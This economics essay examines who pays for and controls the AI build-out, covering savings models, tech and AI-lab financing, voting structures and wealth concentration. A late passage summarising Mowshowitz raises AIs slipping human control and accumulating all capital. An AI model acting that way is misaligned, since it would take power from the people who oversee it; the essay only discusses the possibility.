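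The investor looks ahead and adds up, over all future years and with distant years counting for less,

extra cost of outside finance − worker saving it brings in

and starts cutting back when this total becomes positive. If wages are falling, the near years favour worker finance and the distant years count against it. As time passes the good years drop out of the sum, and the total turns positive while the current year is still a good one. The investor therefore begins to withdraw while worker saving is still worth more than it costs.

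Suppose a bank has ten branches that collect deposits from workers and will start losing money in five years. If closing them all at once is expensive and closing one a year is cheap, it makes sense to close the first few while they are still profitable. If the bank could close them all overnight at no cost, it would wait the full five years. Starting early therefore makes sense only if investors can foresee the decline and closing branches quickly costs more than closing them gradually.

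It also requires outside finance to cost more than the investor's own money, which Edhan and Hellman assume. They say their results about reliance depend on this extra cost, but they don't estimate its size. If workers' money cost no more than the investor's own, the investor would have no reason to give it up. An extra cost is plausible for a young company whose prospects lenders can't judge, but less obvious for a large company that can borrow cheaply or a bank with plenty of low-interest deposits.

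The extra cost of outside money also affects whether the investor ever stops relying on it completely. If the last bit costs almost nothing extra, reliance may shrink without ever reaching zero. If every unit always carries some extra cost and wages collapse, reliance ends within a finite time, provided that reducing it doesn't keep getting harder.

None of this shows when breakaway happens. Edhan and Hellman assume here that any investment plan can be funded, so an investor might stop using workers' savings before breakaway or keep using them long after. But if Edhan and Hellman are right about the cost, whatever bargaining power workers have as savers could decline before their savings do.

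### Who owns the profits that owners save

Workers who fund machines receive income in return, such as interest or a share of the profits, but the model doesn't track who receives it. It counts saving out of wages as worker saving and saving out of profits as non-labour saving, whoever owns the profits. When a nurse's pension fund reinvests its dividends, for example, that counts as non-labour saving. This is the model's main limit for questions about a small class, because non-labour saving may belong to many people outside that class.

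The approach goes back to the economist Nicholas Kaldor. In his 1955 theory, as Edhan and Hellman describe it, an economy's total saving depends on how income is divided between wages and profits, because people save different fractions of each. Luigi Pasinetti extended the theory in 1962 to include the profits that workers receive on the capital they acquire by saving. Total profits then differ from capitalists' income, so a test based on total profits can't show what happens to capitalists' income.

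In the illustration, non-labour income at breakaway is 55, and owners save 22 of it. Suppose a small class owns two thirds of all capital and artificial labour, and everyone else owns the remaining third through pensions and other savings. The class then receives about 36.7 and saves 14.7. Everyone else saves the other 7.3, so a third of the money for automation still comes from outside the class, even though automation is paying for itself as measured by B.

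If the small class owns two thirds of the capital and saves 40 percent of its income, it can provide all 22 only if non-labour income rises to 82.5, which would cut wages from 45 to 17.5. If it owned only half of the capital, it would fall short even with wages at zero, since 40 percent of 50 is 20. With two thirds of the capital and wages still at 45, it would have to save 60 percent of its income.

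The error can also run in the other direction. The salaries of chief executives and star programmers count as labour income, so what they save from them counts as workers' saving, even if they belong to the small class. B could then be negative even though the class already has all the money it needs. Without knowing who receives which income, we cannot tell which error is larger.

Pension savings, like the bank deposits of the hundred households, give the majority little say over what their money funds. The small class could therefore keep running an economy it couldn't have paid for alone, unless enough savers or the people who manage their money acted together.

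Who owns capital may also affect how much people save. A pension fund reinvests while its members work and pays out when they retire. If retirees sell their shares and spend the proceeds, someone else has to save to buy those shares. With widely spread ownership, less than 40 percent of non-labour income might therefore go into new machines, and a shortage like the one Sachs and Kotlikoff describe could return. A few families that never spend their capital don't have this problem, so concentrated ownership could bring breakaway sooner.

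Edhan and Hellman can't test this, because they hold the saving rate for each source of income fixed. They say *Who Owns the AI?*, a 2026 paper by Lagarda, Marin and Verastegui, studies how ownership of AI capital affects household income, saving and the building of new capital. They suggest that it could be combined with their own model in cases where saving depends on who receives the income from automation.

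### When owners already do all the saving

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) assumes that workers own nothing and spend their whole wage, while a separate group of capitalists owns everything and does all the saving. Since workers finance none of the investment in this model, a lack of workers' savings can't hold back automation. The open question is whether the capitalists want to invest enough.

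They value wealth for its own sake, as the richest households do in Fornaro and Wolf's model. In the long run, the return they require for holding their wealth W is

ρ / (1 + θ × W)

where ρ is their impatience and θ is the strength of their taste for wealth. If ρ is 5 percent, capitalists with very little wealth want a return of about 5 percent, but once θ × W reaches 1 they are content with 2.5. AI gives them more to own. Because AI capital does the work of people, it gives other capital something to work with, and the return stays level for a while as both grow. A large enough stock of capital can then sustain itself, since its owners have become rich enough to accept what it earns.

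Capitalists who price shares correctly in an economy with little capital won't invest enough to cross the threshold to the high-capital state. In Caballero's model, crossing it takes a period of overvaluation, when investors expect too much from AI, share prices rise and firms build more. If firms build past the threshold before investors lower their expectations, share prices fall but the capital remains and keeps growing. If share prices fall before that point, the economy returns to where it began. Capitalists pay for the boom by consuming less, and they bear the fall in share prices. In the high-capital state, workers earn higher wages but a smaller share of income.

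Caballero describes his figures as illustrative and assumes that workers and capitalists are separate groups, so he doesn't show that a small class could fund automation in reality. Edhan and Hellman's condition is that enough non-labour income exists to pay for automation, and Caballero adds that its owners must choose to spend it that way.

His model and *Robots Are Us* also make opposite predictions about interest rates. In the *Robots Are Us* simulation where output falls, interest rates end up more than twice as high as before because capital has become scarce. Caballero expects them to rise during the boom but end up lower, because rich owners save so much. He cites a 2025 study by Andrews and Farboodi, which found that yields on long-term US government bonds fall around the release of major AI models. This fits his prediction better than a coming shortage of capital, but it is only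 weak support, since yields would also fall if investors thought AI would soon put people out of work and depress spending.

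## Who pays for the AI build-out and who controls it

In Caballero's model, capitalists pay for the whole AI boom. The actual boom of 2025 and 2026 also uses money from many other people, including some who have never bought a share.

Four American companies do much of the building: Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Their capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lasting buildings and equipment, was about $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware relayed in 2026. After their first-quarter results, they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracked how their plans changed over the year. The last column of the table comes from a Turkish summary of the companies' accounts, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*.

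| Billions of dollars | Plan for 2026 in January | Plan in July | Plan in October | Spent by end of September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 175.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 132 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 | 106 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 83.1 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 | 496.7 |

Fitzgerald himself counts more than $515 billion for the nine months, probably because he includes finance leases, under which a company pays for equipment in instalments. Some of the money goes to things other than AI. Amazon, for instance, spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion. Microsoft cut its plan in October only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

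### From cash to borrowing

Most of this money comes from customers. Operating cash flow is roughly what a company has left after paying its staff, suppliers and taxes. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies had $401.7 billion of operating cash flow and spent $257.4 billion on capital expenditure, which left $144.3 billion. In the same months of 2026, they had $498 billion and spent $496.7 billion.

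Capital spending rose by about $239 billion between the two periods, and growth in operating cash flow covered $96 billion of that. Alphabet and Meta freed up about $66 billion more by stopping share buybacks, which pay cash out to shareholders. The other $77 billion had to come from borrowing, selling shares, running down reserves or cutting other uses of cash.

Combining the four companies' figures makes their position look more comfortable than it is, because Microsoft's cash doesn't pay for Amazon's data centres. In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) was $18.6 billion at Microsoft but minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times.

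In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, predicted that the companies funding the AI build-out would have to shift from cash flow to debt (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees 2026, *Financing the AI boom*). They have since borrowed mostly by issuing bonds. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

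*The economics of the AI boom* puts the total cost for 2026 at about $786 billion, somewhat more than the four companies plan to spend. Roughly 60 percent comes from internal cash, 22 percent from bonds, and 18 percent from off-balance-sheet vehicles and private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks). This is one researcher's estimate, and any such split depends partly on how the money is labelled. If a company borrows $20 billion and pays its shareholders $20 billion in the same year, the loan could equally be counted as funding its data centres or the payments to shareholders.

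BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) explains how the off-balance-sheet financing works. A technology company and outside investors set up a separate firm, in which the technology company usually holds a minority stake. The firm borrows from private lenders to build or buy a data centre. The technology company then signs a long lease, and the firm uses the rent to repay the lenders. Meta, for example, is putting up 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Other investors and lenders must provide the remaining $33 billion or so, relying largely on Meta's promise to pay rent.

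Commitments like this now far exceed a year's capital spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that hadn't started yet.

### Where the laboratories get their money

The companies that develop the best-known AI models depend much more on outside investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO* and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). In November it sold shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO) that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The co-founders sold about $2 billion of those shares, and Anthropic received the rest of the proceeds.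 The $81.3 billion included a $26 billion private placement, in which the chip maker Nvidia was to buy $10 billion of stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

Before its IPO, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of the prospectus. But it has promised to spend far more than it raised. Estimates of its commitments range from $417 billion for leases of computing power and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*) to about $800 billion (Mowshowitz 2026). The gap probably reflects different ways of counting. Reuters put the commitments at at least $518 billion over ten years. Anthropic must pay about 80 percent of that even if it doesn't use all the capacity, according to 24 Chasa's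 *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*. The $518 billion averages $52 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $67 billion at a yearly rate, so it could afford this only if its customers kept paying at that rate and its other costs stayed low.

OpenAI had not gone public by December 2026. In February and March 2026, it announced that its latest funding round totaled $122 billion, with up to $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The round valued OpenAI at $852 billion. In September, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but this figure comes from press reports, not from OpenAI.

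SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns the AI developer xAI. In 2025 SpaceX lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.7 billion, and $12.7 billion of its $20.7 billion in capital spending went to AI, according to International Business Times UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*. The bank Goldman Sachs led a $20 billion loan to the company in March 2026. SpaceX's IPO followed in June and eventually raised $85.7 billion, according to Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. That is slightly less than the $88.1 billion SpaceX planned to invest in 2026 alone, and it plans to invest $278 billion in 2027.

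Some of the laboratories' money comes from the companies that sell to them, an arrangement called supplier finance. Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г* reports that in November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spending $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. The full investment would cover half of that order, which benefits both companies because Microsoft's cloud runs largely on Nvidia's chips. Amazon, another of Anthropic's cloud suppliers, has committed up to $33 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Laboratories also pay one another. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years for computing power, so Anthropic's customers now help pay for a rival's data centres.

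Supplier finance can make demand look stronger than it is, because a supplier's own investments pay for part of its sales. Outside money is still necessary, though, since customers or other investors have to pay for the other half of Anthropic's order.

### Money from people who never chose to invest

Alphabet had revenue of $127.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Advertising brought in $82.0 billion, and subscriptions, platforms and devices another $14.3 billion, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. About three quarters of Alphabet's revenue therefore depends on large numbers of people watching videos, searching and buying what they see advertised. Advertisers recover the cost of their ads by selling products such as shampoo and insurance, so shoppers who have never paid Google anything help fund its data centres. Like the supermarket in the discussion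 of Kalecki, Alphabet profits from what other firms' employees spend.

Anthropic depends less directly on consumer spending. Five customers provided a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, and about 250 were each spending more than $10 million a year. Many of its business customers sell to the public, so a fall in consumer spending would probably affect Anthropic later than it affects Alphabet.

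Pension savers also help fund the build-out, often without knowing it. Investors in the funding round Anthropic announced in September 2025 included Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and the sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Singapore. Pension funds and insurers also buy bonds and invest in private credit. BIS officials warned that off-balance-sheet deals were increasing insurers' exposure to the big technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026).

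The European Central Bank modelled what would happen if AI revenue disappointed and the losses spread through private credit. Pension funds would lose 5 to 6 percent of their assets, insurers about 4 percent, and banks at most 1.3 percent of their equity, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). This is a stress scenario, not a forecast, but Fortune (2026) reported that the BIS has pointed out that similar investment booms in the past ended in recessions.

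Some people do choose to invest. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of its IPO shares for small investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Those shares would be worth about $16 billion at most, a fairly small sum next to the bonds.

Taxpayers contribute in ways that are harder to add up. The US government provides about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue, but it gets launches and satellite services in return, so this isn't a subsidy in the usual sense. Tax breaks come closer to one. Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and a 2025 federal law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. At the federal tax rate of 21 percent, a profitable company that buys $100 billion of servers can cut its first-year tax bill by $21 billion. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would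 save it only about $4 billion in the first year. The government collects most of the difference later, so in effect it lends the company about $17 billion without interest. Deferring tax also raises operating cash flow, so some of the "internal cash" in the 60 percent estimate is tax that companies haven't paid yet.

### How much the richest could pay

Could a handful of very rich people have paid for all this themselves? The two big listings of 2026 make a rough estimate possible.

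Based on his votes, Musk must have owned at least roughly 45 percent of SpaceX before its IPO. He had about 85 percent of the votes and 94 percent of the shares that carry ten votes each, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. The IPO valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, so a 45 percent stake was worth about $800 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders together held about 1.7 billion shares, including options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. These were worth $141 billion at the IPO price of $83.

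These eight people had about $940 billion on paper, more than the roughly $730 billion of capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026. They might not be able to raise the full $940 billion, though.

| How the eight might raise money | Amount | Share of the four companies' 2026 capex |
|---|---|---|
| Sell everything at the IPO price | $940 billion | 129% |
| Borrow a quarter of the shares' value | $235 billion | 32% |
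| Sell 5% of each company in a year, after tax | $125 billion | 17% |

The first row is unrealistic because the price would fall long before the founders had sold all their shares. SpaceX and Anthropic each sold only about 5 percent of their shares in the two largest IPOs ever. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as were available, so the founders could probably have sold more, but buyers in a popular offering often order more than they want because they expect to receive less. The price is also unstable. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and were trading at about $95 by the afternoon, which cut the value of the founders' holdings by about $28 billion.

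The second row assumes that banks would lend only a quarter of the shares' value, to protect themselves against a fall in price. The third shows what would be left from a sale about the size of each IPO after the top federal capital gains tax of 23.8 percent. The Anthropic founders would run out of shares in less than two years if they kept selling at that rate.

A wider group, the holders of the ten largest fortunes on Forbes's 2025 list, had about $1.8 trillion in total, equal to two and a half years of the same capex. But these fortunes also consist largely of shares, in several cases shares in the companies building the data centres, so much of this wealth would disappear if the build-out failed.

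When a founder sells shares to pay for a data centre, the buyers supply the cash. If the buyers are pension funds, pension savings have paid for the data centre. As a group, the rich can finance the build-out only from income they don't spend, including profits their companies retain, or by selling assets to people outside the group. Retained profits are therefore a better guide than paper wealth to what the rich can contribute, though some of those profits belong to smaller shareholders.

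### More votes than money

An investor in an ordinary company gets one vote per share, so control is roughly proportional to the money at stake. A company with dual-class shares gives some shares more votes than others. If the founders' shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founders can outvote everyone else with just over 9 percent of the shares.

Anthropic's structure goes further, separating votes from financial stakes almost entirely. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits. The founders' other shares are about 9 percent of the company, judging by the $1.5 trillion valuation. If they approved a project that destroyed $100 billion of the company's value, they would lose about $9 billion and the other owners would lose the rest. Each founder has one vote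 on how the Class F share votes, so if a simple majority is enough, any four of them can decide a shareholder vote on those matters.

Public investors and all other holders of ordinary shares together have at most the other 49.9 percent. Strategic partners hold much of their stake in shares that normally carry no votes, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A company can therefore invest billions in Anthropic without getting a vote on what Anthropic does, though its contracts may give it other influence.

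Anthropic's founders share control with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and can remove a majority of the board. The trust has up to five trustees, none with a financial stake, and is meant to protect the company's public purpose as well as its profits. But Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay. If fewer than three remain in the founders' company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share loses its power. According to Mowshowitz, the trust would then run Anthropic.

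SpaceX uses the more familiar arrangement, but Musk's power there is even greater. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. Musk has nearly all of them, so he can choose most of the directors himself. Dissatisfied shareholders can't easily sue, because they need at least 3 percent of the stock between them, worth about $53 billion at the IPO valuation, and an arbitration rule prevents them from bringing a class action. Tesla, Musk's car company, had no such threshold when a shareholder with nine shares sued over Musk's pay package and initially won.

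A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, it announced that the foundation would own about 26 percent of the business and appoint its whole board. No founder has a majority of the votes at OpenAI, but neither the public nor the company's investors choose the foundation's directors.

The four big spenders distribute shareholder votes differently. Google and Facebook gave their founders extra votes before going public, and Alphabet and Meta kept these arrangements. Those two companies account for 43 percent of what the four spent in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon and Microsoft have one vote per share, so their shareholders could in principle replace the board.

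Many of those votes belong to index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500. Millions of people save through these funds, but the fund managers normally cast the votes. The largest managers are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which have begun to let some clients choose between voting policies. A manager may be among the largest shareholders of both Amazon and Microsoft while putting up little of its own money. Fund managers sometimes vote against executives, but they rarely try to decide what a company builds. So even where each share has one vote, most savers have no say in the build-out, and executives direct it unless something goes badly wrong.

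### Whose expansion it is

Judging by who provides the money and who holds the votes, a few people direct an expansion that many others help to finance. Those few contribute through their share of the profits that the companies reinvest. Internal cash pays for an estimated 60 percent of the build-out, and it counts as non-labour saving in Edhan and Hellman's test for breakaway, whoever owns the shares. How much of that cash comes from a small class depends on how widely the shares are held. The other 40 percent comes from lenders and outside investors, few of whom have any say in what the companies build.

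A founder who controls a company's votes still depends on outside investors if the company doesn't have enough cash. Lenders can refuse, and shareholders who dislike the spending can sell. Shareholders did sell after the third-quarter results of 2026, when the big technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value. Selling doesn't remove a founder who has most of the votes, but it lowers the share price, so the company has to issue more shares to raise the same amount. Microsoft can largely ignore this because it still has cash left after its capital spending. SpaceX can't, because the $278 billion it plans to invest in 2027 is more than three times what its IPO raised. Musk can approve that plan without any other shareholder's vote, but unless SpaceX's revenue grows enormously, he will need a great deal of other people's money to carry it out.

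## Whether ownership concentrates or spreads

The profits that pay for most of the AI build-out belong to shareholders. In the United States, where the largest AI companies are based, a small part of the population holds most of the shares.

| American households | Share of all wealth | Share of company shares and mutual funds |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 32.5% | 50.2% |
| Richest 10%, including the richest 1% | about 68% | 87.3% |
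| Poorer half | 2.3% | 1.1% |

These figures are based on data from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The 32.5 and 2.3 percent come from *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026), and the 32.5 percent share is the highest since records began in 1989. The 68 percent is an estimate based on a CBS News report that the richest 1 percent owned 31.7 percent of all wealth in the third quarter of 2025, about as much as the bottom 90 percent combined. The last column comes from the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). Its top figure is for the third quarter of 2025, and the other two are for the first quarter of 2026. The column leaves out shares that people hold through workplace pension plans, so ownership is probably somewhat wider than these figures show.

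Households between the middle and the richest tenth held 17.2 percent of company shares in 1989, 21.2 percent in 2002 and 11.6 percent in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve. Nearly all of the fall came before 2018, so the AI boom didn't cause it. The boom has mostly helped people who already owned shares. *Wealth boom meets price shock in US* (Fakti.bg, relaying Reuters) reports that household wealth grew by about $26 trillion between the end of Joe Biden's presidency and mid-2026, and that less than $500 billion of that went to the poorer half of households. Within the top 1 percent, the wealth of the richest 0.1 percent has more than doubled since 2019, while the rest gained 68 percent, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*.

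### From unequal wealth to unequal income

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, starts its argument about inequality from figures like these. Concentrated ownership doesn't make incomes very unequal if the assets earn little. For example, two firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, but this makes hardly anyone poorer. Capital has usually earned between 20 and 40 percent of income in rich countries. If AI pushes that share towards 100 percent, the distribution of income will approach the distribution of wealth.

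Suppose the richest 1 percent receive 8 percent of all wages (an invented figure) and 32.5 percent of all capital income. If capital income makes up 40 percent of national income, they receive about 18 percent of the total. If it makes up 80 percent, they receive about 28 percent, and if it makes up all of it, they receive 32.5 percent. In that last case, the poorer half would receive 2.3 percent of national income before any redistribution.

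That assumes every kind of wealth pays equally well. Trammell and Patel expect company shares to gain much more than ordinary houses, which make up about half of what the poorer half owns. If only shares produced income, the richest 1 percent would receive about half of all income and the poorer half about 1 percent. Nearly two thirds of American households own their homes, but real estate has already fallen from close to half of household assets in the mid-2000s to a record low of 32.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to McGeever in *Move over real estate, Wall St now drives US spending*.

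### How fast fortunes pull apart

So far we have assumed that the distribution of wealth stays fixed. Trammell and Patel think it would become steadily more unequal in an automated economy, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns.

If wages have vanished, a group's wealth grows each year by its return times the share of income it saves. At a return of 10 percent, a group that saves 80 percent of its income grows by 8 percent a year, and one that saves 40 percent grows by 4 percent. The first group's wealth doubles relative to the second's in

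ln 2 / ln(1.08/1.04) ≈ 18 years

| Returns (first group, second group) | Saving rates (first group, second group) | Years for relative wealth to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10% | 80%, 40% | 18 |
| 12%, 8% | 60%, 60% | 31 |
| 12%, 8% | 80%, 40% | 12 |
| 20%, 20% | 80%, 40% | 10 |

In the case worked above, if the first group starts with a third of all wealth, it owns half after 18 years, two thirds after 37 and four fifths after 55. It reaches these shares sooner if the economy grows faster.

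Even the slower savers in this example double their wealth about every 18 years. People with nothing to invest are left out, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Today they can start saving out of wages. In 2025 the median household headed by someone under 35 had $33,000 in wealth, against $504,000 for those headed by someone 75 or older, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. Most of the young can hope to close much of that gap by working. Without wages they would have to inherit, and a family that spent its fortune could never rebuild it. Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich families to use more trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital.

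People who save a lot can still lose their fortunes by investing badly. Suppose an investment either doubles your money or loses 60 percent of it each year, with equal odds. The average gain is 20 percent, but someone who puts in everything will typically lose about 11 percent a year, because one doubling and one loss together leave 80 percent of the starting sum. Someone who puts in a third and keeps the rest in cash will typically gain about 3 percent a year. The formula for calculating that share is called the Kelly rule. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investments to choose from, those who roughly follow this rule will eventually own almost everything.

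### Investments that small savers can't buy

But people don't all have the same investments to choose from. Trammell and Patel estimate that private firms, whose shares the public can't buy, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. They think the share has grown because more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess. Only large investors can pay to investigate it properly. If a few people eventually held nearly all wealth, firms would have little reason to go public.

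The 19 percent figure compares the value of closely held shares with the assets of non-financial corporations, so it can rise just because investors value private firms more highly, and many of those firms are family businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Anthropic is a better example. When the public could finally buy its shares in November 2026, the company was worth about 50 percent more than the valuation private investors had paid in May. But people who bought in November still became part-owners, and AI might make it cheaper to pool small savings and invest them well.

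Unequal access to investments could divide people into classes even if everyone were equally patient. In Bond and Kremens's (2026) model, households split into capitalists and workers because they differ in this access. As a hypothetical example, suppose every household will save only if it can earn more than 5 percent. Some can buy into private funds that pay 8 percent, so they save and accumulate wealth. The rest have only bank deposits that pay 3 percent, so they reasonably spend their wages and own nothing.

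Real households don't divide so neatly. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, note that people with the highest pay usually have a lot of capital income too. They avoid separate classes and ask how automation changes the return that everyone gets on wealth. In textbook models it changes nothing in the long run, because people respond to a higher return by saving until it falls back. Moll and his co-authors assume that families now and then run through their whole fortune, which keeps capital scarce enough for the higher return to last. In their baseline model

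r − ρ = p × γ × a

where r is the return on wealth, ρ is people's impatience, p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption, and a is capital's share of income after depreciation. A fortune that survives grows by (r − ρ)/γ a year, which is p × a. When automation doubles capital's share of income, surviving fortunes grow twice as fast.

The model's measure of inequality at the top, which runs from 0 to 1, equals a. At 0.54, the richest tenth of the top 1 percent receive about 35 percent of that group's income, and at 0.65 they receive about 45 percent. Using a fuller version of the model, Moll and colleagues find that automating routine jobs since 1980 could have raised this measure for American incomes from 0.54 to 0.65, about three quarters of the actual increase. That estimate is probably too high, because they attribute the whole fall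 in the labour share to automation. They also estimate that the return on wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, although safe interest rates have fallen.

In the model, the measure of inequality does not depend on the chance of losing a fortune. If heirs squandered half as many fortunes, more capital would accumulate, the return on capital would fall, and the surviving fortunes would grow half as fast. This counts against Trammell and Patel, who expect inequality to grow without limit partly because trusts and longer lives will preserve fortunes. But the result holds only if more capital lowers returns. Under full automation returns might not fall, and then nothing in the model would offset the effect of preserving more fortunes.

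### Where accumulation might stop

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise the capital share but doubts that it will reach 100 percent. He argues that this would require either machines to become perfect substitutes for people in everything or capital to keep growing forever. Capital keeps growing only while an extra machine earns more than its depreciation plus the return savers require to delay spending.

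Rapid progress makes this harder, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. Albrecht suggests that cutting-edge AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value a year. If savers also want a 3 percent return, the next machine has to earn 33 percent of its price each year, and so does every later one. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with 70 or 80 percent of income going to capital and the rest to workers.

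Capital may be able to earn the required 33 percent, though that sounds very high. In the earlier example, capital was worth three years' output, so it would earn 33 percent before depreciation if it received all the income, and power stations and buildings depreciate much more slowly than chips. Albrecht's stronger objection is that returns have to stay that high at every level of capital. Shortages of land or energy could lower them as capital grows.

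Albrecht's reply also doesn't address most of the inequality spiral. To keep the argument simple, he treats inequality as the split between workers and owners, which he calls a big assumption. With capital at 70 percent of income, patient owners with good access to investments would still grow richer faster than other owners. Wages would slow this by letting newcomers save, but wages would make up only 30 percent of income.

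### Whether owners could keep what they own

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that extreme inequality follows from the essay's premises, but he objects that it never defends some of them, such as that humans keep control of AI and that the law protects private property without limit, even when one family owns a galaxy. He finds the property assumption especially odd because the essay also recommends heavy taxes on wealth, which he regards as a mild failure to respect property. If AIs are allowed to own property and invest better than people do, he expects them to end up with all the capital, in which case neither a small class nor the public would own the economy.

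Mowshowitz expects voters to tax or confiscate the largest fortunes if they stay in charge. Otherwise, whoever has taken control will decide how wealth is distributed, and anything the rest receive will be charity. He doesn't mind inequality itself and would happily let others own galaxies if he were rich and safe, but he accepts that enough wealth gives its owners power.

This is a good reason to distrust forecasts about who will own what in 200 years, but a weaker reason to ignore the next 20, when courts will probably still enforce most contracts and the shares people hold now will still pay their owners. It also applies to attempts to spread ownership, because a citizen's share in a public fund is also a property right, and people with no other source of power might find it hard to defend.

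### Meade's choice

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade feared that automation would leave a few enormously rich owners and a large population with little to do except wait on them as butlers, footmen and kitchen maids. He called such a society a "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise" and looked for ways to avoid it, whereas Ricardo had recommended large households of servants as good for employment.

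He doubted that unions could do it by pushing up wages, since employers would hire fewer people. Taxes and benefits would help, but he worried that very high rates would discourage work and enterprise. He preferred a property-owning democracy, in which nearly everyone has substantial capital, and he wanted heavy taxes on large gifts and inheritances to bring it about. He also saw a use for state-owned property, with the income going to everybody.

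Broad ownership might help the economy as a whole too. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* compares a scenario where ownership is concentrated and automation ends up lowering consumption with one where ownership is broader and automation raises it. The scenarios also differ in how productive AI is and whose jobs it affects, so they don't isolate the effect of ownership.

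Even if capital were shared out equally, ownership could concentrate again. Suppose 1 percent of people then save 80 percent of their income, and everyone else saves 40 percent. At a return of 10 percent, the big savers own half of all capital after about 120 years. At 20 percent, it takes about 64 years. Ownership concentrates much faster when people sell their shares, as in Russia in the 1990s, when many people quickly sold the privatisation vouchers the state had given them.

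The methods people have proposed since Meade differ in whose agreement they need and in what the majority gets.

| Method | Who would have to agree | Income for the majority | Control for the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive tax on capital | Legislatures in most countries that could host the machines | Yes, if governments pay it out | Only if people receive capital instead of cash |
| Tax on consumption, shared out equally | One legislature | Yes | No |
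| Investment account for every child | One legislature | Yes, but years later | Little, if fund managers cast the votes |
| National wealth fund | A legislature, and whoever supplies the money | Depends on the payout rule | Indirectly, through the government |
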